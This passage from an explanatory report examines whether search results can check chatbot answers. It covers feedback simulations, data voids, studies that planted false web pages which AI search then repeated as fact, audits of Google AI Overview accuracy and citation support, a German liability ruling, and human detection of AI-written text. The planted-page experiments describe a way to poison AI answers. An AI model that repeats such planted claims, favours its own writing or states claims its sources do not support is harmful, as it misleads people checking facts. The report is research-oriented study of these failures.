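| Replace all | New articles replace every page | 10 | 88.1% | 91.2% |
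| Replace one | One article replaces one original page | 20 | 88.1% | 94.7% |
| Searchable pool | One article joins the pool, and software retrieves the ten best-matching passages | 30 | 77.2% | 75.4% |

The searchable pool is the most realistic design because an article enters the context only if the search selects it over others. In the other two designs, the software puts the articles there directly. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also collapsed on most questions in the replace-one design.

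Druck and Smith counted a comparison question as collapsed if all ten answers named the same things, even in different words. For a general question, every pair of answers they sampled had to be paraphrases of each other. The overall figure of 79.6% therefore reflects agreement in substance. It includes some questions whose answers were uniform from the start, as they were for 2% to 3% of the comparison questions in the table and 21% to 32% of the general ones. When Druck and Smith ran the simulation without adding the model's articles, the answers stayed varied.

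Their question about the best Twitch streamers shows how the replace-one design makes answers converge. The model started with six web pages, including Wikipedia's list of the most-followed channels and an article from the gaming site Dexerto. The software expanded one answer into an article and replaced one of the six pages with it. The next ten answers could draw on the finished list in that article, so they moved towards it, and the next article repeated more of it. As this continued, the streamer xQc went from appearing in half of the answers to appearing in all of them, while Ninja, at first a frequent choice, disappeared.

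Nothing had changed on Twitch in the meantime. Names that appear in more of the first answers are somewhat less likely to drop out later, but across the searchable-pool runs, even names that appeared in all ten first answers later dropped out about 7% to 10% of the time.

Replacing one page with an article written by the model had almost as much effect as replacing every page. In the replace-one design, 22.8% of comparison questions had collapsed after the first swap, compared with 28.7% after all the pages had been replaced.

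### Whether models favour their own writing

This strong effect fits the finding that models cited articles based on their own answers about four times as often as other AI-written pages. Such articles might be better sources because they answer the question directly, so Graphite had GPT-5.2 score the pages and compared only those with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance. The model still cited 38.2% of its own articles, compared with 13.3% of the original pages. After adjustment for all eight quality scores, being the model's own work raised an article's chance of being cited by about 26 percentage points, while being AI-written did not raise it.

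Druck and Smith call this self-bias, but they can't tell whether the model responds to its own style or to an answer it would have given anyway. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, provides some evidence on this by reanalysing an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, where five models chose between human and AI descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them only 36% of the time. But the models picked their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than their shared preference for AI text would predict, a difference that chance could explain. An effect of 3.4 points or more would probably have shown up in the data.

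Żatuchin contrasts this with an experiment in which models wrote background passages for questions and then answered from them. The models tended to favour their own passages, but each passage also repeated what the model that wrote it would already have answered. Graphite's articles have the same problem. If agreement matters more than style, a page written by a person could get the same advantage, as long as it contained the mistake the model was already likely to make.

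Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 showed no overall preference for their own text when answering factual questions from short passages. The AI passages were rewrites of human ones, so they didn't start from the model's own answer. GPT-3.5 rated correct human passages as more suitable than its own false ones. On one of the two sets of questions, Llama 2 rated its own false passages as more suitable than correct human ones, so a model can't always be relied on to spot its own errors.

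### What the simulations leave open about facts

Druck and Smith left out factual questions, so their result shows a loss of variety but doesn't show whether errors increased. The 79.6% figure is also a poor forecast for real searches, because the real web, unlike their simulated one, would keep gaining new rankings of streamers and corrections of old mistakes.

An older simulation did use factual questions. In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) took 200 questions from each of four public collections and had five models, including GPT-3.5, answer them from retrieved texts. They added the answers to the searchable texts and repeated the process for ten rounds. The share of correct answers stayed about the same throughout, but between the first round and the last, the share of questions with a correct text among the top five results fell by an average of 21.4% on one collection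 and 19.4% on another.

The correct texts disappeared mainly from the results for questions the models got wrong. By the tenth round, the top five results for those questions almost never contained the right answer, while the results for correctly answered questions almost always did. Search had become a worse way to check answers, even though the answers were no less accurate, because the pages that could expose a mistake no longer appeared.

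The setup made this outcome more likely than it would be on the web. Five models each added one text per question in every round, so after ten rounds each question had about fifty machine-written texts, enough to fill the top 50 results by volume alone. Human texts did fall below 10% of those results. The simulation also had no new human pages and no links or reputations to rank by. It measured only whether the right answer appeared, but if the remaining texts gave several different wrong answers, a reader would still have reason to doubt the chatbot.

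A better experiment would start with factual questions on well-covered and thinly covered subjects, and record a chatbot's right and wrong answers. The researchers would turn a realistic share of these answers into articles and add them to a copy of the web, while continuing to add new pages written by people. They would search for each question before and after adding the articles, and count how often the results or the AI summary confirmed the chatbot's right answers and how often they repeated its wrong ones. A second run with human-written articles containing the same mistakes would show whether AI authorship makes a difference.

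Average accuracy could miss the effect. Suppose the chatbot is wrong on 10% of questions. Search confirms 90% of its right answers both before and after the change, but the share of its mistakes that search repeats rises from 5% to 20%. The likelihood ratio of a confirmation would fall from 18 to 4.5, but the search results would change on only 1.5% of all questions.

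## Invented claims and questions with few good sources

How often search repeats a chatbot's mistakes probably varies a lot by question. People who see copied errors as an old problem expect most of them to occur in data voids, which are questions that few good pages address. Several well-known failures of AI search fit this expectation, because only a handful of pages addressed the question and those pages were false.

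An AI summary depends on the pages the software retrieves. If eight pages give the right answer and one gives a wrong one, the model can compare them, and so can a reader who opens the links. If the wrong page is the only one on the subject, a model that reports its sources faithfully will repeat the error. The model may still reject the page because of something it learned in training, but training is little help with a name or an event that somebody has just made up.

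### How many rocks to eat

In May 2024, a Google AI Overview recommended eating at least one small rock a day and attributed the advice to geologists at Berkeley, as the BBC journalist Thomas Germain recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The answer drew on a satirical article on a geological software company's website, a publisher that looked relevant to a question about rocks. Google blamed a data void, meaning a shortage of good sources on the question, and said practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before screenshots of the answer spread.

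Google said the overview "faithfully linked to one of the only websites that tackled the question". The answer therefore met Google's standard of being backed up by a top result. It would also have passed an audit that checked only whether the cited page supported the claim.

Google responded with more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited the use of satirical and humorous content, and relied less on forum posts for advice. These changes should catch many jokes, but they wouldn't stop a false page that was meant seriously. Google also stressed that people rarely type such queries. The rocks question is rare, but search engines receive many different rare questions, and a person checking an unusual claim is likely to ask one.

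### Voids on familiar subjects

A data void can also open on a well-covered subject if the searcher uses unusual words. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Golebiewski and boyd, who introduced the idea of data voids. During a 2018 scandal, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" at first returned separate groups of pages with different political slants. Voids also form when news has just broken, when somebody coins a term, and when an old term falls out of use and reliable publishers stop writing about it.

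This especially affects non-experts, who often don't know the professional name for what they want to check. A chatbot may also give them a made-up name. Anyone who searches for it will mostly find pages that use it, and people who know it is wrong have had no reason to write about it. One example is "Perspective", the name of an update that Perplexity described to Lily Ray.

### The invented eye disease

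Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, wanted to show her students how a chatbot can turn a loose mention on the web into an established fact. She and her team invented bixonimania, a condition that supposedly causes sore eyes and darkened eyelids after too much blue light from screens. The name first appeared in March 2024 in one of two posts on the blogging site Medium. On 26 April and 6 May, the team posted two papers on a preprint server, a site for studies that have not been peer reviewed.

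Both the disease's name and the papers about it contained plenty of signs that it was invented. Doctors use the ending "-mania" for psychiatric conditions, not for eye diseases. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "the Lying Loser", and his university and its city don't exist. According to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, the text included the sentence "This entire paper is made up" and said the 50 participants were made up too. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise, and the listed funders included the Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*.

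Chatbots presented the disease as real anyway. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that excessive exposure to blue light caused it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Osmanovic Thunström had planned the experiment around training data, which developers collect from large web archives, but Copilot, at least, had probably found the material by searching the web. These answers came within about six weeks of the first blog post, and companies usually take longer than that to train and release a model.

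Some of these answers came from questions that named bixonimania, and others from questions about eyelid colour and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen, and even then it listed other conditions first. Real doctors have written a great deal about red eyelids, so the chatbot could draw on good pages as well as the false papers when asked about symptoms, but there were no good pages on the word "bixonimania".

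A paper on dark skin around the eyes, published in the peer-reviewed journal Cureus, then cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Anyone who doubted a chatbot's answer could now find blog posts, preprints and a journal article that all seemed to confirm it, although all of them traced back to one team in Gothenburg. Osmanovic Thunström believes the Cureus paper also made chatbots more likely to present the disease as real, but she has not measured this. Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026.

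Smithsonian magazine infers that the scientists who cited the preprints hadn't read them. If so, they skipped the source, like a searcher who reads only the summary. Anyone opening either preprint would have noticed the joke within a minute, but a chatbot's summary left out the cartoon characters and kept the medical description.

The preprint server has since removed both papers. After the journal Nature described the experiment in April 2026, several chatbots began to give correct answers. A search for bixonimania now leads to news reports and a Wikipedia article about the hoax, so the subject is no longer a data void. The corrections took two years and needed coverage in a famous journal. False claims on obscure subjects will rarely get that much attention.

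### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026, Germain tested whether one page on a little-visited personal website could have a similar effect. He wrote an article that ranked technology journalists by their ability to eat hot dogs, based on an invented contest in South Dakota, and put himself first. Within 24 hours, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact. When he contacted the companies, they said they already knew about the problem and were working on it.

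Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then published a rival article claiming she was the champion, but the AI answer still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because his own BBC report had repeated the claim, even though it explained that the claim was false. If he is right, a correction can make a falsehood more prominent. Google had also attributed the wrong answer about melting eggs to the Ars Technica article that debunked it.

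Germain had also invented a ranking of traffic police who were good with hula hoops. When a Scientific American interviewer searched for it during their conversation, an AI Overview named a nonexistent sergeant in Portland. The BBC report had explained the trick to a large audience, but nobody had published a correction of this second claim, and the AI Overview still repeated it.

Germain told Scientific American that companies were influencing AI answers about health and money in the same way, in one case with a fake study of a medical product. He also cited a study that found that in about 44% of cases, ChatGPT relied on a blog post in which a company ranked itself first among its competitors. A reader on the company's site can see who wrote the ranking and discount it, but an AI answer may not mention that the company wrote it.

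### How often one false page gets through

In a larger experiment, Guerra and colleagues invented 56 harmless falsehoods about business, health, law, politics and technology, and had ChatGPT write a web page for each. One page claimed that small aircraft are always red and linked this to an air show in Singapore. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about all 56 falsehoods, using neutral, excited and sceptical wording.

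The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers. Nearly all of these answers included the page's content as well as a link. Pages on obscure new websites never appeared, so publishing a falsehood doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will find it. Questions tied to recent news were the most vulnerable, and those that suggested a conspiracy were the least, perhaps because the models answered them more cautiously.

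ChatGPT had written the pages, but it repeated their claims no more often than the other two services did. Graphite, by contrast, found that a model strongly preferred articles based on its own answers. Such a preference matters when a model can choose between pages, but here it often had only one that addressed the question.

The wording of the question had little effect on whether the planted page appeared, but a larger effect on whether the answer warned the reader about it. The table combines the results for the three services.

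| Wording of the question | Answers in which the planted page appeared | Share of answers using its content that carried a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Excited | 34% | 25% |
| Neutral | 31% | 16% |
| Sceptical | 28% | 41% |

Guerra and colleagues conclude that scepticism helps only weakly, but its two effects are more useful in combination. With neutral wording, 25% of all answers passed on planted content without a warning, compared with about 15% with sceptical wording. The difference in the first column may be due to chance, but the effect on warnings is statistically clearer. Voicing doubt therefore gives a person some protection, but they will still sometimes receive an invented fact with no hint that it rests on one page.

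### Whether good coverage prevents the problem

Guerra and colleagues didn't test well-covered subjects, so their 31% can't show that AI answers are worse on subjects with few good sources. But one of their 56 falsehoods was attached to a heavily reported story, the release of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and it got into only one of nine answers. They treat this result as an anecdote.

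Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) provide a better comparison in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They asked four chatbots 13 questions based on Russian disinformation, several times each. Three questions were about broad claims that major news outlets had debunked, and ten were about much more specific claims. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claim, while 34 answers (8%) cited Pravda, a network of websites linked to the Kremlin. All 34 were answers to the specific questions, 14 to questions taken from an earlier NewsGuard report and 20 to questions that closely matched stories found only on Pravda sites.

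This supports the idea that chatbots turn to poor sources when they have nothing better, but that idea explains the false answers less well. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so at least 17 of the 21 false answers had some other basis. Most answers that cited Pravda cautioned the reader in some way. But of those that did not endorse the claim, about a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", so someone checking a fabricated story could think the facts were in dispute. The study also included only three broad questions, too few to show that well-covered subjects are safe.

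NPR reports that Morgan Wack found AI tools do worse where reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are plentiful. As reported, the finding doesn't separate these two conditions, which need different remedies. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers on these questions once the articles enter its training data. If so, one good page can help even when a search fails to retrieve it, but only for models trained after the page was published.

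These results, the symptom questions about bixonimania, and Grokipedia's appearance mainly on obscure subjects make it likely that good coverage of a subject reduces the danger, but they don't show that the danger is confined to data voids. A popular misconception can fill hundreds of pages, and a chatbot that learned it in training will find many that agree. Good information may also go unused, as when Google's software took the wrong Roman sundial answer from a page that also had the right one.

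### From planted claims to ordinary mistakes

People deliberately planted the falsehoods about bixonimania, hot dogs and red aircraft, and mostly tested them by asking about the invented thing directly. Nobody else had written about it, so a search could find no other sources. A chatbot's ordinary mistake is more often a wrong date, dose or name for something real, and an existing page may contradict it. A search can also return the mistake only if somebody has published it. The success rates of these tests are therefore a poor estimate of how often search confirms a chatbot's own errors.

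But people who need to check an answer are more likely than other searchers to be asking about something with few good sources. Chatbots tend to make more mistakes on subjects that little has been written about, and laypeople also know the least about these subjects. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 questions are thinly covered, and that a chatbot gets 20% of these wrong but only 2% of the other 900. It makes 20 mistakes on the thinly covered questions and 18 on the rest, so a tenth of the questions produce more than half of the mistakes. If search results repeat 40% of the mistakes on thinly covered questions and 5% of the others, they confirm about nine of the 38 mistakes, or 23%. These figures are invented, but they show how a problem mostly limited to obscure questions could still make search a considerably weaker check.

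Many medical and legal questions have few good sources. There may be thousands of pages about each of two common drugs but almost none about taking both with a particular kidney disease. A search may correctly find no reliable source that addresses the question. A list of links can show this, because it fills up with shops, forum posts and pages about something else, but a summary of one poor page can look just like a summary of fifty good ones.

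## How accurate AI summaries are and whether their links support them

Someone who checks a chatbot's answer and gets an AI Overview has to judge both whether the overview is right and whether its links support it. Google's advice to eat rocks was wrong, but the linked page supported it. An overview can also give the right date for an event but link to pages that don't mention it, so the reader has to search again to confirm the date.

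A claim is supported if the pages cited for it state it. Researchers can test this by comparing it with those pages, without knowing whether the claim is true. To test accuracy, they need a reliable answer from another source.

### The test for the New York Times

At the request of the New York Times, the AI start-up Oumi tested how accurate Google's AI summaries are and whether their links support them. It searched Google for 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark for how accurately models answer factual questions. It ran the searches in October 2025, when the Gemini 2 model was writing the answers to the hardest questions, and again in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3.

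| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews with the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that the links did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Overviews both correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |

The last row follows from the other two, and Oumi's own figure for February is 39%. Google's answers became more accurate between the two tests, but readers became less likely to get a correct answer that they could fully confirm from the links.

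Google's AI overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the correct year was 1986. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the answer drew on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information, so a reader who opened all three might still not have known the year. Another mistake was much easier to catch. The overview included the false claim that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but it linked to the organization's website, which lists him as a member.

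Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the newspaper that the study had "serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Wrong answers in the benchmark could account for some of the 9% of overviews that Oumi counted as errors in February. They are less likely to explain the improvement since October, because both tests used the same questions. SimpleQA is also unusually hard, because its developers chose questions that at least one AI model had got wrong. Google probably does better on everyday searches, but people who doubt a chatbot's answer may well be asking harder questions than most searchers.

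Oumi checked whether the links supported an answer with its own AI model, HallOumi, which makes mistakes. *Does the Citation Matter?* compared a version of HallOumi with human coders on 100 statements from overviews about health. The coders judged 67% of the statements supported, but HallOumi classified 54% as supported. If HallOumi++, the version Oumi used, is similarly strict, the true share of correct answers without full support is below 56%.

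The rise from 37% to 56% could also reflect longer answers. If each claim independently had a 5% chance of lacking support, 37% of answers with nine claims and 56% of answers with sixteen claims would contain at least one unsupported claim. The rise therefore doesn't prove that individual claims in Google's answers became more likely to lack support.

### An audit of 98,020 claims

Xu and colleagues, at Washington University in St. Louis, used real searches instead of a benchmark. They ran 55,393 trending queries from spring 2026 and got 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into single factual claims, about 13 per overview, and compared each claim with the full text of the pages the overview cited.

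| What the cited pages contained | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Direct support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Loose support | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars ceremony should end at about 10:30 p.m. |
| Conflicting information | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 |
| A contradiction | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (it only loops around it) |
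| No mention of the claim | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. Most of these were omissions, where no cited page addressed the claim. Two people relabelled 100 of the model's verdicts, and their agreed label matched the model's on 98.

The true share of unsupported claims may be lower than 11%, because the researchers' software didn't read pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated the figure, because an overview could report the correct temperature but the forecast page had often changed by the time the software read it.

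Cited pages supported 94.8% of claims about health and 93.7% of those about politics, but only about 86% of those about shopping, even excluding queries about trending products. Xu and colleagues suggest that Google may apply stricter rules to subjects where mistakes do more harm.

### Whether the linked sites are credible

Xu and colleagues also compared the websites cited in overviews with those in the ordinary results for the same query. They used a credibility score from 0 to 1 that combines expert and public ratings of news sites, on which Reuters scores 1.0 and Facebook about 0.41. Sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73, and those on the rest of the first page averaged 0.61.

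Much of this gap comes from social media and video sites, which supplied half of the links on the first page but only 14% of those in overviews. The overviews' advantage disappears when they are compared with the top few results, which are the ones people mostly read. The first ordinary result had an average score of 0.78, against 0.74 for the overview's sites on the same queries. The first five results scored about the same as the overview, and only the longer list was clearly worse. The score covers only 60% of the overview links and 49% of the others.

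*Does the Citation Matter?* found that, on health questions, the top five search results did slightly better than the pages cited in AI overviews on four of six quality criteria, such as whether the page names a qualified author or a recognised medical institution. The overviews relied more on commercial health sites such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on hospitals and government services.

Xu and colleagues found little relation between how credible an AI overview's sources were and what share of its claims those sources supported. So a reader who sees a respected source cited for a claim still has to open the page to find out whether it supports the claim.

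### Why 11% and 56% are compatible

Oumi counted whole answers rather than individual claims, as Xu and colleagues did. According to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times article, Oumi classed an answer as "ungrounded" if its links "did not completely support the information they provided". One unsupported detail can therefore make an answer count as ungrounded, even if its links support everything else.

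Suppose 100 overviews contain ten claims each, or 1,000 in all. If 110 of those claims lack support and they are spread across 56 overviews, about two in each, then 11% of claims are unsupported and 56% of overviews contain at least one unsupported claim.

The data from Xu and colleagues follow this pattern. Of the overviews they could check, 41.9% had support for every claim, and the other 58.1% averaged about 2.5 unsupported claims. If every claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, about 22% of overviews with 13 claims would have been fully supported. The actual share was higher because unsupported claims cluster in certain overviews. In 2.7% of overviews, fewer than half of the claims had support.

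The 58% and 56% figures are close partly by luck, because Oumi looked only at correct answers, asked harder questions and used a different grading model.

### A much lower figure for health

*Does the Citation Matter?* found far less support for individual statements, a difference the counting method doesn't explain. In September 2026, the researchers ran 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. HallOumi classified 47.1% of the cited statements as supported. After correcting for its strictness, the researchers estimated 56.7%, with a range of 45% to 69%. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no link. One overview told the parent of a child who had bumped their head to keep the child awake, but none of the links cited for that advice supported it.

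This is far below the 94.8% that Xu and colleagues found for health, but the two tests differ in several ways. The HealthBench questions were long, with a median of 31 words, and most required detailed medical knowledge. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, while the health audit appears to have checked only the pages linked to that statement. The audit also used longer statements, about seven for each overview, and a statement could fail because of one missing detail. Xu and colleagues' figure is probably a better guide to short, popular health queries, and the audit's figure to the complicated questions people might ask a chatbot first.

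OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. 93.4% of overviews passed a general criterion of containing no factual errors. But for 2,065 overviews, physicians had listed specific wrong or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of those overviews contained at least one. A broad check for errors can therefore miss mistakes that a specialist knows to look for, and a layperson is likely to miss them too.

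Overviews that were better supported by their links were no more accurate or complete. The correlation was 0.01, and overviews with no links scored about as well as those with links. This may be because Gemini writes much of the answer from what it learned in training and the software then adds links to pages that seem to match, but the study can't test this. The scores also measure falsehood only roughly, since 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost were for missing content.

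If overviews do rely heavily on what their models learned in training, they could repeat a chatbot's mistake even when none of the linked pages contains it, so they are a weaker check than their links suggest.

### Pregnancy questions and conspiracy theories

In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) searched Google in April 2025 for 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care, most taken from real searches. People, rather than a model, graded nearly all of the results. For 322 questions, Google showed both an overview and a featured snippet, so the researchers could compare two answers on the same page.

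The two answers were inconsistent in 32.3% of these pairs. They directly contradicted each other in only 1.8% of pairs, for example when one called something safe and the other called it unsafe. Their numbers didn't match in 18.7% of all pairs and in 57.4% of pairs for questions beginning with "when". The remaining inconsistent pairs, 11.8% of the total, mostly differed on points such as how serious a risk was or whom the advice applied to.

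The audit didn't establish which answer was right, and two different age ranges for a baby's development may both be reasonable. But a visible conflict can help someone checking an answer, because it shows that the question needs more research. Only about a fifth of the searches showed readers both answers.

Only 11% of the overviews and 7% of the snippets advised readers to consult a health professional. Hu and colleagues consider these rates worryingly low, though they acknowledge that no agreed standard exists for which questions need such advice.

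They also tested whether the overviews followed the slant of a question's wording. They compared 118 questions in neutral, positive and negative versions, asking for example whether juice is "safe" or "unsafe" for infants, and found no clear sign of this. A small effect could have gone unnoticed in a sample of this size.

Query wording mattered more in a study of conspiracy theories that Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026) describe in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*. For a week in January 2026, they collected Google results about two theories, using both neutral queries and queries that a believer might type. The older theory is that aircraft trails are "chemtrails", part of a secret programme to change the weather or climate. The newer is that "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea, are a plot to monitor and control residents.

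Most overviews for believers' queries rejected the theories, but they often did little more than label them misinformation. On 15-minute cities, 12.5% of overviews presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. One query that mentioned "control" returned an overview in which critics worried about the line between convenience and surveillance.

The overviews handled chemtrails better. This fits the idea that AI answers are weaker on newer subjects with fewer good sources, but two theories are too few to test it. Google had also demoted poor results about chemtrails after researchers criticised it in 2015. Among the ordinary links, believers' queries also returned YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories.

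### The Munich ruling

A German court has considered whether the links under an overview relieve Google of responsibility for the overview's claims. Two related publishing companies went to Munich's regional court over accusations of scams and subscription traps in Google's overviews. The accusations appeared when somebody searched for the company name with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, the court granted most of the interim injunction the companies sought against Google.

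The overviews had mixed up the publishers with other companies. None of the linked pages connected the publishers to those companies, and the first source listed, a law firm's warning about another business, didn't mention the publishers. The court therefore treated the overviews as Google's own statements, which made Google directly liable. German courts had given search engines more protection for ordinary results, because those only point to other people's pages.

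Google argued that readers could check an overview by following its links and generally knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court accepted that readers might be able to check but ruled that Google was still liable. It compared an overview to a newspaper's front page, where the publisher is responsible for a statement that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. These overviews gave a complete answer with no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers normally had no reason to look further. The court added that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

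Google puts "AI responses may include mistakes" under its AI answers, according to The Decoder. It also told the court that some of the accusations matched complaints in customer reviews and forums. But the court pointed out that Google could have compared the overviews with their sources and hadn't, even after the publishers complained. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

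Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal. No decision on the appeal seems to have come out by early December. German law on this question is still developing, and a Berlin court ruled on another AI search case days after the Munich judgment, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026).

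### What a checker can learn from the links

In the Munich case, a reader who opened the links would have had good reason to doubt the overview. Missing support is usually a weaker warning, because many correct overviews lack it too. In Oumi's February test, about 51% of overviews were correct but not fully supported by their links, and 9% were wrong. Even if every wrong overview lacked full support, 51 of every 60 overviews without it, or 85%, would still have been correct. Finding that the links didn't fully support an overview would then lower a reader's confidence in it only from 91% to 85%.

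Readers can learn more by checking only the sentence that answers their question against the linked pages. If a page contradicts it, as happened with 2.7% of claims in the Washington University audit, the overview probably misstates its source, or its sources disagree. If none of the pages mentions it, the reader has no evidence for it except a second language model's output, and needs to search again.

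If a linked page contains the claim, the overview hasn't distorted it. But the page and the overview still count as one source, so the reader has to find out who wrote the page and what they based the claim on.

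## Whether readers can recognise AI-written text and discount it

Someone who opens a page cited in an AI Overview could give that page less weight if a language model seems to have written it. This works only if they recognise AI-written text and lower their trust by roughly the right amount. Most people struggle to recognise it, and even a reader who always did would learn less from this than they might expect.

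### Misleading cues

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) tested whether people could recognise text written by models that predate ChatGPT. Across six experiments, 4,600 participants read self-descriptions like those on job, dating and home-rental sites and judged which ones a model had written. In the three main experiments, they were right 50% to 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Paying participants for accuracy or giving them immediate feedback made no clear difference.

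The participants tended to suspect the same texts because they shared mistaken ideas about how models write. They took grammatical errors, long words and unusual phrases as signs of AI, although all three pointed to a human author. They took first-person wording and mentions of family as signs of a human author, but these were about equally common in both kinds of text. Nonsense and repetition were better clues, and a rule based only on those two was right 58.8% of the time.

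Jakesch and colleagues selected AI texts with the features people associate with human writing. Participants judged 65.7% of these to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the texts that people had written. A publisher that wanted to hide its use of AI could exploit the same features.

### Readers who know how models write

Some people are much better at recognising AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, paid nine people to judge whether English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words were written by a human or by AI. Each AI article had the same title and subtitle as a human one from a publication such as the New York Times or Scientific American.

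Nine readers judged the same first batch of 60 articles, half of them written by AI. The four who didn't use language models for writing flagged 56.7% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also about 52% of the human ones, and they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. The five who often used models for writing flagged 92.7% of the AI articles and only about 4% of the human ones.

These five then judged four more batches, including AI articles that a model had paraphrased or written with instructions to avoid the usual signs. Their majority vote was right on 299 of the 300 articles. They looked for words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", stock sentence patterns, and quotations in which every expert sounds alike.

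Both results can be true, partly because a short dating profile offers fewer clues than an article. Experience with AI text probably matters too, since the two groups in the second study read the same 60 articles. The five experts' results don't show how well frequent users do in general, because the group is small and Russell and colleagues recruited four of them for their resemblance to an early high scorer.

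Voting also hid individual failures. One expert caught only five of the 30 articles by o1-pro, an OpenAI model that came out during the study, and none of the 30 that o1-pro had disguised. If five readers each miss 7% of AI articles independently, a majority vote will miss fewer than one in 250, but a person checking an answer usually reads alone.

In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants gave 2,318 ratings of news texts and could not reliably tell AI from human writing. However, about 98% of the texts came from models, which left few human ones for comparison, and none of the models was newer than GPT-4o. Knowing the subject evidently isn't enough to recognise AI text reliably. In *Confidence without consensus?*, clinicians recognised 49.3% of AI-written urology abstracts and 62.4% of human ones. In *The detectability paradox*, medical experts were right about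 60% of the time on medical reports. In a study included in the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI academic texts and 64% of human ones.

The 19 annotators in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026) told AI-written text from human text with an average accuracy of 87.6% across nine languages. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. One reader who knew how research papers build an argument correctly judged whether a human or an AI had written 108 of 120 introductions to linguistics papers. Human writers often left out a standard part of the argument, while the models nearly always included every part. With a basic prompt, GPT-5.5's most common sequence of three steps appeared in 57% of its introductions,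 compared with 25% for the most common human sequence.

Readers who can't recognise AI-written text themselves can now ask a chatbot. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Recognising AI-written text may therefore soon be easier than discounting it, at least for people who think to ask.

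Unaided readers may suspect that a text is AI-written partly because they notice errors in it. Participants in *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) recognised 58.6% of false AI texts as machine-written, but only 44.6% of true ones. This difference helps someone checking a claim a little, but if they suspect AI because the claim looks wrong, the suspicion isn't a second reason to doubt it.

### Publishers rarely say

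If publishers labelled AI text, readers wouldn't need to guess. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,507 online articles from the summer of 2025 through a detector. The articles came from 1,528 American newspapers. The detector flagged 9.1% of them, 5.2% as AI-written and the rest as a mixture of human and AI writing. It flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones.

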